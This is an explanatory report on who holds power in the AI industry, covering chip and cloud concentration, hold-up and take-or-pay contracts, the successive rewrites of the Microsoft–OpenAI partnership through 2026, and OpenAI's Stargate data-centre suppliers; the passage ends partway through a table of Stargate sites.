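# Frontier AI Developers, Big Tech and Governments: Who Holds Power in the AI Industry

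## The layers of the AI industry and what power over it means

The artificial intelligence (AI) industry consists of the companies that train AI models, the suppliers of the chips and data centres the models run on, and the companies that offer the resulting products to users. A frontier developer trains models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else, and companies like them are usually called labs. Big tech means the companies that were dominant before the AI boom: Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Apple. Google is also a frontier developer.

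Until about 2024 the labs depended on one or two big tech companies for money, computing and customers. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were buying from several rival suppliers at once, and Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was no longer exclusive. Whether the labs have displaced big tech is disputed, partly because people disagree about what to measure. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business ties from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. Google has the most ties. OpenAI ranks first under PageRank, which gives extra weight to ties with well-connected firms, and Nvidia, the chip designer, has the most organisations within two steps downstream of it. The search began from 36 model providers and counted reported ties rather than dollars, so these rankings don't establish which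 firms can dictate terms to others.

### From chips to customers

Companies at the bottom layer of the industry sell accelerators, processors that do the large volume of arithmetic that neural networks require. Nvidia designs most of them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the leading supplier's share at about 86% in 2025. AMD is a smaller rival, and Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Nvidia relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

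Akimitsu compares the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 (the square of 90). Cloud services score 1,410, and the use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine equal-sized firms would produce. On this evidence, concentration falls steadily from the factory towards the user.

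Cloud providers buy the chips, house them in data centres and rent out the computing. They commonly charge by the hour for each chip, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), though a lab that needs whole data centres signs a compute commitment, a contract to buy a stated amount over future years. The three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Oracle and CoreWeave are smaller. Akimitsu puts the hyperscalers' combined market share at 63%, but that figure covers every kind of cloud service. Ordinary storage and business software probably still bring in most of the revenue, so the figure is a poor guide to who holds the AI computing. Entering the market is expensive. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital equipment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence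 markets*, a July 2026 brief from the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries.

Models are the next layer. Developers sell them by subscription, or by the token (a fragment of a word) to programmers who build them into other software. The main sellers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. This looks like the part of the industry most open to competition. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the price of a given quality of model fell by nearly 80%, and a model that offered the best quality for its price held that lead for only a few months.

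The low concentration score for models may understate concentration elsewhere, because Akimitsu computed it from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many different models, and its users are presumably the most willing to switch. Chatbot traffic is much more concentrated. The Chinese commentator 防冷涂的腊 (2026), in *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* ("Winner takes all, or a hundred flowers?"), reported that in May 2026 ChatGPT drew 52.7% of worldwide traffic to chatbot websites, Google's Gemini 27.3% and Claude 8.9%. The squares of those three shares alone add up to about 3,600, twice the American threshold. A year earlier ChatGPT had 76.4%, so the market is opening up, but two or three firms still hold most of it.

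Those figures describe distribution, the layer that reaches customers. Consumers use models through apps and websites, Google's search engine, and Android and Apple devices. Businesses buy from the labs directly, through a cloud provider that resells the models, or inside software they already use, such as Microsoft 365. The hyperscalers therefore have several roles at once in their dealings with the labs. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists them as sellers of computing to the labs, a sales channel for the labs' models, and investors.

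Few companies work in every layer:

| Company | Chips | Data centres | Models | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, Gemini app |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon Web Services | Nova | cloud customers, Alexa |
| Microsoft | buys mostly from Nvidia | Azure | MAI, plus access to OpenAI's | Windows, Microsoft 365, Azure |
| Meta | buys most | mainly for its own use | its own | Facebook, Instagram |
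| OpenAI | buys or rents | rents most | GPT | ChatGPT, direct sales, clouds |
| Anthropic | rents most | rents most | Claude | Claude apps, direct sales, clouds |

Only Google is strong in every layer. The OECD worries that such firms can favour their own products or bundle AI with products customers already have, even while model prices keep falling.

### The bargain of 2019 to 2023

The labs began with almost nothing in this table except models. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and put in a reported $10 billion more in 2023. According to a 2025 account by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big tech, OpenAI got cloud computing at a fraction of the usual cost, and Microsoft got exclusivity, billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue. Exclusivity here means that only one partner may host, license or sell a lab's models. Anthropic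 made deals with Google and Amazon, and never had a single backer as OpenAI did. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, starting with $1.25 billion for a minority stake.

Some of the support in deals of this period was cloud credit, which a company can spend only with the provider that issued it. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* treats this credit as a means of control in itself, because it steers a young company towards building on the investor's systems. The investor also gets the money back as sales.

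In December 2023, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, wrote an essay for *MIT Technology Review* whose title described AI as "owned by Big Tech". Dwayne Monroe quoted it at length in The Nation's *Silicon Landlords*. Their argument was more about dependence than shareholdings. They wrote that progress came from building ever larger systems, which needed computing power that developers could get only from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Developers then needed the same three firms' enormous reach to sell their models. Microsoft had just gained a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board, but they thought this mattered less than computing power, data and access to the market. They concluded that, with very few exceptions, "there is no AI without Big Tech". Myers West was blunter in *How Big Tech Is Co-opting the Rising Stars of Artificial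 Intelligence*: "There really isn't a path out of it."

This seems about right as a description of 2023, and critics weren't the only ones who held this view. The business analyst Ben Thompson wrote in January of that year that Microsoft was the best placed of the five big companies because it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, from mid-2025, he still thought Microsoft had most of the leverage over OpenAI, though only until their contract ran out in 2030.

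As a forecast, the argument can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. A lab might find computing and customers outside big tech, which would refute it. Or a lab might spread its business over several big tech firms, so that no single firm could hurt it much but it still needed the group. Whether this counts as displacement depends on whether one sees big tech as a bloc or as a set of rivals. In 2025, AI Now already saw the partnerships moving from exclusivity towards mutual dependence, and did not think the change had hurt big tech.

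### Five kinds of power

"Leverage" in these arguments covers several different things, and a company can have plenty of one and none of another.

One source of power is ownership of a scarce input. This power depends partly on how much of the buyer's cost the input makes up. A small percentage rise in the input's price raises the buyer's cost per unit by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. Suppose computing is 60% of a lab's costs. A 10% rise in its price then adds about 6% to the total. Akimitsu's contrasting case is gallium, a metal used in chips, of which China produces about 99%. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, but the chip can't be made without it. An owner of computing can threaten to charge more or to refuse supply, and a cloud provider that also sells models has a motive to refuse.

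A company has less power over partners that can switch to someone else. A lab with contracts at three cloud providers can turn down a bad renewal offer from one of them, even if it owns no data centre. Switching usually takes work, though. Software tuned for Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic has built on, needs reworking before it runs well on Nvidia's. The labs' customers can switch too. Stratechery pointed out that Cursor, a coding tool that resells Anthropic's models, could easily move to a better model.

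Voting power in a company need not match the amount of money invested. At Alphabet, one class of shares carries ten votes each, so the founders control the company with a minority of the stock. Big tech companies, by contrast, have large stakes in the labs but do not control them. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would together own about a third of OpenAI once all promised investments arrived, though he acknowledged that his arithmetic was rough and that these were not controlling positions. Contracts can also give investors the kind of power that votes do. AI Now judged in 2025 that Microsoft could in effect block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

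The value of being able to reach customers is harder to judge than the 2023 essay assumed. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match OpenAI's at much lower cost. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. AI Now read this as a sign that cheap models favour companies that already have products and customers, but one day's trading is weak evidence. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing and gained little ground in search, while ChatGPT won its audience with no established product behind it. However, Gemini's share of chatbot traffic tripled in the year to May 2026. Google's search engine and phones may well explain this, but better models may too.

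Finally, governments can block sales without owning chips or shares or having customers. Cen and colleagues report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2026 if Nvidia was allowed to sell its H200 chip in China. Both companies wanted the deal, but neither could decide whether it would happen. China used the same power in 2024, when it banned exports of gallium to the United States. This power can close a market much more easily than it can make a company build something, but companies cannot get around it by switching suppliers.

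### Hold-up and take-or-pay

Bargaining power can also shift during a single deal, usually through what economists call hold-up. One party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other uses that fact to demand better terms. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), in *Oliver Hart*, traces the idea to Oliver Williamson and its formal treatment to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who start from the premise that nobody writing a contract can foresee everything.

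In an invented example, a cloud firm considers building a $10 billion data centre to suit one lab. The lab expects to earn $15 billion from it and offers to pay $13 billion over the data centre's life. If the lab withdrew, the cloud firm could rent the building to others for only $6 billion.

Before construction, the cloud firm has the stronger bargaining position, at least if other providers have no spare capacity. It has not yet spent its $10 billion, and the lab has nowhere to train its next model. The cloud firm can therefore ask for a higher price, a share of revenue or exclusivity.

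Once the cloud firm has spent the $10 billion on the building, the lab can say it will pay only $7 billion instead of $13 billion. The cloud firm loses $3 billion if it accepts, but it would lose $4 billion if it took $6 billion from someone else. A careful firm foresees this and refuses to build without protection, and then both sides lose a project that would have been profitable for both.

How much the lab can extract depends on what the cloud firm's next-best customer would pay. In a severe shortage of computing capacity, other labs might pay $12 billion for the same building, and the lab's threat to leave would be worth at most $1 billion. A glut would make the threat worth more.

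The standard protection is a take-or-pay clause, under which the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses what it ordered. If the lab in the example owes at least $11 billion, it cannot credibly threaten to leave. The clause shifts risk to the lab, which must pay even if customers for its models never appear. The cloud firm still bears some risk, because a lab that cannot find $11 billion may persuade it to settle for less and avoid a bankruptcy. As *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) summarises the older theory, contracts protect an investor well when the investment raises the investor's own gains, for example by lowering its costs. When the benefit goes mainly to the customer, as with a data centre built to a lab's needs, a contract that both sides can reopen may protect the investor no better than having no contract.

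Hold-up can affect the lab too. Suppose the lab has spent two years adapting its software to the cloud firm's chips. When the contract comes up for renewal, the cloud firm can exploit those sunk costs by raising the price. It may not even need to do that. *Going Headless?* (2026), which applies Williamson's idea to small AI companies that sell through a larger platform, notes that changes in bundling, placement or refund rules can alter what a revenue share is worth even if the percentage stays the same. It advises negotiating minimum terms and rights on exit, and being wary of investments that only one partner can use.

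The other remedy is ownership. In Grossman and Hart's theory, an asset's owner bargains from a stronger position because it can refuse to trade, so the party whose investment matters most should own the asset. This gives cloud providers a motive to train their own models and labs a motive to build their own data centres. A lab that builds its own no longer depends on a provider that can reopen the terms, but it has to find the $10 billion itself.

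## Microsoft and OpenAI: how the exclusive partnership ended

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract three times between January 2025 and April 2026, and bargaining power shifted a little each time. The original deal gave Microsoft three exclusive rights. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. Its cloud, Azure, was the only one that could offer OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to build OpenAI's technology into its own products. The companies ended these rights at different times, and Microsoft got something in return for each.

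Some terms also depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had publicly defined this as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. These are the main terms as the companies have published them:

| Term | Before 2025 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of new computing | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal | OpenAI chooses, and buys $250bn more from Azure | OpenAI chooses |
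| Sale of the API | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, with a few exceptions | any cloud, Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | exclusive | exclusive, to 2030 | exclusive until AGI, runs to 2032 | non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | share of revenue | same, to 2030 | same, until a panel verifies AGI | same percentage to 2030, with a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | share of revenue | same | same | none |
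| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, then an expert panel | no bearing on the licence or the payments |

### Money and computing in return for exclusivity

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 (Edwards, 2025, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*) and had invested $13.8 billion in total by October 2025, according to GeekWire. The money paid for computing that OpenAI could hardly have afforded from its own sales. Microsoft got frontier models for Bing and its Copilot assistants without training them. Businesses that wanted OpenAI's models from a cloud provider had to use Azure, which helped Microsoft's cloud sales early in the AI boom, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

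OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling OpenAI products on Azure.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* also describes a ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI without OpenAI. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which might let it end or change Microsoft's rights, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft had rebuilt a good part of its software around models it might lose if OpenAI made that declaration, and there is no agreed test for AGI. This was an unusual form of hold-up, a threat that can affect negotiations even if nobody carries it out.

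### January 2025: first refusal instead of exclusive supply

Being OpenAI's only permitted supplier could become a burden for Microsoft. It had to either pay for every data centre OpenAI wanted or let OpenAI go without, which hurt Microsoft's own investment in the company.

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity would become a right of first refusal. Such a right generally requires the buyer to offer each new contract to the holder before signing with anyone else. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own additional capacity, mainly for research and training. The changes came with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with Oracle and others. Microsoft said OpenAI had also made a large new Azure commitment, but gave no figure.

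OpenAI could now get computing capacity elsewhere when Microsoft didn't want to build it. Microsoft probably gave up little, because it could take the contracts it liked and leave the rest to others. It also kept an advantage over rivals, since a cloud firm has less reason to bid aggressively if Microsoft can take the contract after the firm has spent months preparing an offer.

By July 2025 OpenAI's published list of suppliers included Microsoft's rivals Google Cloud, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2025). OpenAI and Google had finalised their deal in May. Google was therefore under contract to supply OpenAI with computing about 17 months before it began offering OpenAI's frontier models to its own customers. OpenAI's API stayed on Azure throughout, and Microsoft had confirmed in January 2025 that its licence and the revenue sharing would continue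 to 2030.

### October 2025: the recapitalisation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and built its business inside an unusually structured subsidiary, whose investors held claims on future profits. It wanted to replace these claims with something closer to ordinary shares, a change called a recapitalisation. AI Now had judged earlier in the year that Microsoft could in effect block this change. Microsoft could therefore demand concessions in return for its consent.

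Microsoft and OpenAI published their terms on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Microsoft received about 27% of it. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) valued that stake at roughly $135 billion, almost ten times what Microsoft had put in. The percentage counts the claims of employees and investors as if they had already become shares. Microsoft would have had 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, so the drop reflects new investors' money rather than a concession by Microsoft in the talks.

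In the main exchange, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. GeekWire called this a significant concession in return for certainty, which seems fair, since Microsoft traded a chance at all of OpenAI's future orders for a contract covering a very large part of them.

The AGI terms moved in Microsoft's favour. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run to 2032 and include post-AGI models, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which matters for its plans to train its own models. If it used OpenAI's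 technology to do so before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply, but OpenAI put these limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The panel left some uncertainty. Microsoft's exclusive right to the API and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end with AGI, though Microsoft would receive the payments over a longer period. OpenAI could no longer end them on its own, but a great deal of money depended on a few people's opinion about a loosely defined term.

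OpenAI kept its consumer hardware out of Microsoft's licence and gained the right to release open-weight models that met set capability criteria. It could also give US national security customers API access on any cloud. Permission to develop products jointly with other companies proved more important. APIs developed this way had to run on Azure, but any cloud could host other joint products.

### February 2026: Amazon's offer

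That rule depended on people being able to tell an API from other products. Four months later, OpenAI and Amazon announced agreements that made this much harder.

OpenAI announced on February 27 that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company, $15 billion at first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met (*OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and use about 2 gigawatts of computing on Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS would also become the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, which carry out tasks across a company's systems.

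Amazon's $50 billion was for a stake in OpenAI, while the cloud contract and the distribution of Frontier were separate agreements, according to BTW Media. Press accounts often combined all three into a "$50 billion cloud deal". The agreements did depend on one another: *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports that Amazon's remaining $35 billion would lapse if the cloud partnership ended. OpenAI therefore had a great deal to lose if Microsoft could stop AWS from carrying its products.

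OpenAI and Amazon also planned a "stateful runtime environment" on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models. A stateless API treats each request as new, so the customer's software must send everything the model needs to know each time. A stateful environment stores an agent's history, tool connections and permissions, so the agent can resume a long task. If Microsoft's exclusive right covered only stateless access, OpenAI could sell stateful access through Amazon.

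OpenAI and Microsoft explained how the deals fitted together in *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026), issued the same day. They confirmed that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs and would host any stateless calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from a partnership with Amazon. Frontier would also stay on Azure. Microsoft said it was excited about what OpenAI and Amazon would build.

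This arrangement seemed unlikely to last. A language model usually keeps no memory between requests. The surrounding software stores the history and sends the relevant parts back each time, so a stateful product may well make calls that look like stateless ones. The two announcements were also hard to reconcile. According to one, Amazon's Trainium chips would support demand for Frontier, and according to the other, Azure would host Frontier. Perhaps Azure was to serve customers who bought from OpenAI, and AWS those who bought from Amazon, but then Amazon would be running OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Microsoft had paid to prevent.

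On March 18 the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. The dispute was over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS without breaching its agreement with Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026) repeated a remark from a source close to Microsoft, who said the company would sue if Amazon and OpenAI broke the contract. In public, however, Microsoft was confident that OpenAI would keep to the contract, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026).

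The strength of Microsoft's case is hard to judge because the full contract is private. *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that Microsoft saw a possible breach of the "spirit, if not the letter" of the deal. Microsoft would probably have used stronger language if the breach were clear. BTW Media found no sign that Microsoft had filed a lawsuit.

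Winning in court could also have hurt Microsoft. It owned about a quarter of OpenAI, which had committed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of Azure services in the coming years. If a Microsoft victory had cost OpenAI Amazon's $35 billion, Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would have been worth less and the Azure contract would have been riskier. Strategic investors can face this conflict because they may be a company's shareholder, supplier and competitor at the same time. A long lawsuit could also have delayed the product on which OpenAI's deal with Amazon partly depended, so both companies had more to gain from renegotiating their contract than from having a court interpret it.

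### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement on April 27. OpenAI (2026), *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, and Microsoft's matching announcement give the new terms. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage until 2030, regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap that the companies have not published.

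Neither the licence nor the payments are now tied to AGI. Under the October terms, Microsoft's separate right to research methods could end early if the panel verified AGI. The announcements don't mention that right, so the panel's decision may still affect it.

Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products go there first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they require. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrased this as Microsoft being unable or unwilling. The difference could matter in a dispute, because the published wording seems to require both conditions before OpenAI can launch elsewhere first. The wording also doesn't specify how long a product must be on Azure before it can launch elsewhere, so Microsoft's head start could be a valuable six months or a nearly worthless six hours.

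Amazon began offering OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.4, in preview on its Bedrock service the day after the amendment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).

Microsoft and OpenAI said they made the change for flexibility and predictability. Marketing Edge, drawing on Reuters, presented it as a resolution of the conflict over Amazon, and the order of events makes this hard to doubt. The two companies publicly reaffirmed exclusivity in February. A lawsuit was then threatened, they abandoned exclusivity two months after reaffirming it, and an Amazon launch followed the next morning. Competition authorities had also examined the partnership, but neither company gave that as a reason.

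### What the cap is worth

A cap on a revenue share reduces what the recipient gets only if sales do well. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, OpenAI pays Microsoft 10% of its sales for five years, and its sales grow quickly.

| Year | OpenAI's sales | Payment without a cap | Payment with a $20bn total cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| 2 | $40bn | $4bn | $4bn |
| 3 | $60bn | $6bn | $6bn |
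| 4 | $80bn | $8bn | $8bn |
| 5 | $100bn | $10bn | $0 |
| Total | $300bn | $30bn | $20bn |

The cap makes no difference for the first four years. By then OpenAI has paid the full $20 billion and owes nothing more, so Microsoft does not receive the fifth payment, which would have been the largest. If sales had stayed at $20 billion a year, Microsoft would have received $10 billion under either contract. The cap therefore reduces Microsoft's gain if OpenAI succeeds without reducing its risk if OpenAI disappoints.

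Under the AGI clause from October 2025, Microsoft's payments would have ended early if the panel had verified AGI. If that had happened at the end of the second year in this example, Microsoft would have received only $6 billion, its share of $60 billion in sales. Under the April terms it still gets $20 billion. The payments were most likely to end early if OpenAI's technology, and presumably its sales, were growing fastest. Microsoft therefore exchanged an uncapped share that might stop at any time for a capped one that runs to a known date. Whether that was a good trade depends on the size of the real cap and on how likely the panel was to find AGI before 2030.

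Microsoft's payments to OpenAI are simpler. If Microsoft resold $10 billion of OpenAI's products in a year and owed OpenAI 20% of that (again, invented figures), ending the payments would save it $2 billion. This saving has no cap and grows with Microsoft's sales, which gives Microsoft more reason to keep selling OpenAI's models after losing its monopoly on them.

Sales through rival clouds may also help Microsoft. The companies confirmed in a joint statement in February that the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. If this still holds, Microsoft earns money whenever Amazon sells access to OpenAI's models, at least until OpenAI reaches the cap.

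### Why customers buy models from their own cloud provider

Many businesses buy models directly from OpenAI, but exclusivity was worth fighting over because others prefer to buy them through their cloud provider. A large company often has a contract that commits it to spend a certain amount with one provider, usually in return for a discount, and money it spends elsewhere doesn't count toward that amount.

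A hypothetical retailer has committed to spending $50 million with Google Cloud over three years but is on course to use only $44 million. It will owe the remaining $6 million regardless. If it buys $6 million of model access directly from OpenAI, its total bill will be $56 million. If it can buy the same access through Google and count it towards the commitment, the bill will stay at $50 million, so the models add nothing to what it already owes. A lab whose best models aren't available through Google therefore needs them to be good enough to justify the extra $6 million. In 2025, OpenAI's best models weren't available through either Google's or Amazon's catalogue.

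Data is the other reason. A company that keeps its customer records on AWS has already decided who may see them and how to log each access. Sending the records to a model on another cloud means doing that work again, and a bank or hospital may also need a new legal review. In April, Matt Garman, the head of AWS, argued that customers had long wanted OpenAI's models where their applications and data already were (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*). Garman had an obvious interest in this view, but OpenAI acted on it too. In June, it arranged for Oracle's customers to spend their existing cloud credits on its models and on Codex, its coding tool, explaining that businesses often want to buy AI through purchasing processes they already trust (OpenAI, 2026).

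OpenAI's models came to Google's cloud last. On October 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models and Codex were coming to Google Cloud's Model Garden, a catalogue of Google's Gemini models and those of other developers. Customers can use their Google Cloud spending commitments to pay for them. OpenAI promised general availability within weeks and said Microsoft was still its primary cloud partner (summarised in *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden*, 2026).

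OpenAI's launch on Google Cloud began as an invitation-only preview of three models, which customers could use for development and internal testing but not for live products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). The billing arrangements may matter more than the preview. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* that OpenAI usage would appear on the customer's ordinary Google invoice and qualify for a savings plan, which lowers token prices across different developers' models in return for a monthly commitment. A customer on this plan can move from OpenAI to Gemini or Claude without signing a new agreement.

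Google has made a selling point of this. Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* described Google as the only hyperscaler that offers all three leading closed models, whose developers don't publish the trained parameters. Although OpenAI's models compete with Google's Gemini, Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that Google's customers will still pay it for the platform, data services and security whichever model they choose. He expected that once every cloud has the best models, the advantage will go to the provider that manages a company's data and costs best.

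If Leone is right, wider distribution lets OpenAI reach more customers but weakens its hold on each of them. A customer who buys through Google sees OpenAI's models listed beside their closest competitors, and Google controls the list. It isn't yet clear whether the gain outweighs the loss. Six months after the launch on Bedrock, neither Amazon nor OpenAI had published a figure for the extra business it had brought.

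### Did OpenAI escape, or did Microsoft sell at a good price?

On one reading, OpenAI outgrew its dependence on Microsoft. In 2024 it needed Microsoft's permission to buy computing, but by the end of 2025 it no longer did. It then found an investor with $50 billion and a rival cloud, which gave it an alternative to Microsoft and so made it less vulnerable to hold-up. When OpenAI tested the limits of its contract, Microsoft threatened to sue and then gave way. By October 2026, OpenAI's models were available on all three of the largest American clouds, at least in preview.

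The other reading is that Microsoft shed an expensive obligation and kept nearly everything it valued. It has a licence until 2032, a share of OpenAI's sales until 2030, first release of new products and a large stake. OpenAI is also a customer, and Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from it in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, as Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. The average that year was $6 billion a quarter. In the following quarter, the first full one after exclusivity ended, the figure was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

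Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, published on October 28, 2026, show no obvious damage elsewhere either. Azure's revenue grew by 48% over the year. But that revenue includes OpenAI's own purchases, so its growth is weak evidence of whether other customers have begun moving to Amazon.

Much of Microsoft's sales backlog may now depend on OpenAI. On September 30, Microsoft had $677 billion in commercial sales under contract but not yet delivered, up 73% in a year. This implies a backlog of about $391 billion a year earlier, four weeks before OpenAI signed its $250 billion contract. That contract could account for most of the roughly $286 billion increase. If Microsoft had delivered none of it by then, it would make up 37% of the total backlog. The contract's share is lower if deliveries have begun, but any other OpenAI contracts would raise OpenAI's overall share.

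Microsoft's stake has probably shrunk as well. The companies last gave a percentage, about 27%, in October 2025, and in April 2026 they called Microsoft simply "a major shareholder". Amazon's investment was part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. If Microsoft bought no shares in that round and all the money arrived, its stake would fall to about 23%. It would still be worth more than the original $135 billion, because the rise in OpenAI's valuation would far outweigh the dilution.

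The second reading fits 2025 better than 2026. Microsoft seems to have given up exclusive supply willingly, since this spared it the cost of building everything OpenAI wanted and came with a very large order. But it threatened to go to court over its exclusive right of sale, which a company does not usually do over a right it considers a burden. Microsoft may have made the threat to get better terms for its consent, and it did secure an end to its own revenue-share payments and to the AGI clause. Still, there is little sign that it would have given up the right in April without Amazon's offer. Microsoft wanted to keep exclusive sale, but was in a strong enough position to be compensated for losing it.

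Microsoft's revenue is also limited as evidence. Prior notes that Microsoft doesn't disclose its profit on the sales to OpenAI, and data centres full of Nvidia's chips are expensive to run. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion for its purchases, about a quarter of the year's sales. Microsoft has power over OpenAI because it could cut off a large part of OpenAI's computing, but with so much money at stake, it has a strong reason never to do so.

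OpenAI's freedom is also limited by its deal with Amazon, which helped it get out of Microsoft's exclusive terms but contained new ones. Part of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI keeping to that deal. AWS became the only outside distributor of Frontier, the product that had started the dispute. Google's October launch included OpenAI's models and Codex but not Frontier.

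## Stargate: Oracle, chip makers and the United Arab Emirates as OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI's other way to become less dependent on Microsoft was Stargate, a programme of very large data centres that other companies finance, build and mostly own. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank stood beside him. Their companies and MGX, an AI fund backed by Abu Dhabi, were the founding investors.

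The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The $500 billion was a target, and they still had to find most of it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, uses a cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, at which $500 billion would pay for 10 gigawatts. In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that it would have 30 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost $1.5 trillion to build at the same rate. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing by then. Even if it spends all of that, its suppliers must pay for much of the construction first and hope to earn the money back after 2030.

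### What exists in late 2026

Stargate is now more of a brand than a single venture. The main sites have different builders and owners:

| Site | OpenAI's suppliers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, with the developer Crusoe | running, nearly complete |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle, with the developer Vantage | under construction |
| New Mexico ("Project Jupiter") | Oracle | under construction |
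| 10-gigawatt campus | SoftBank's SB Energy | OpenAI signed the lease in August 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi | the Emirati company G42 | first two buildings complete |

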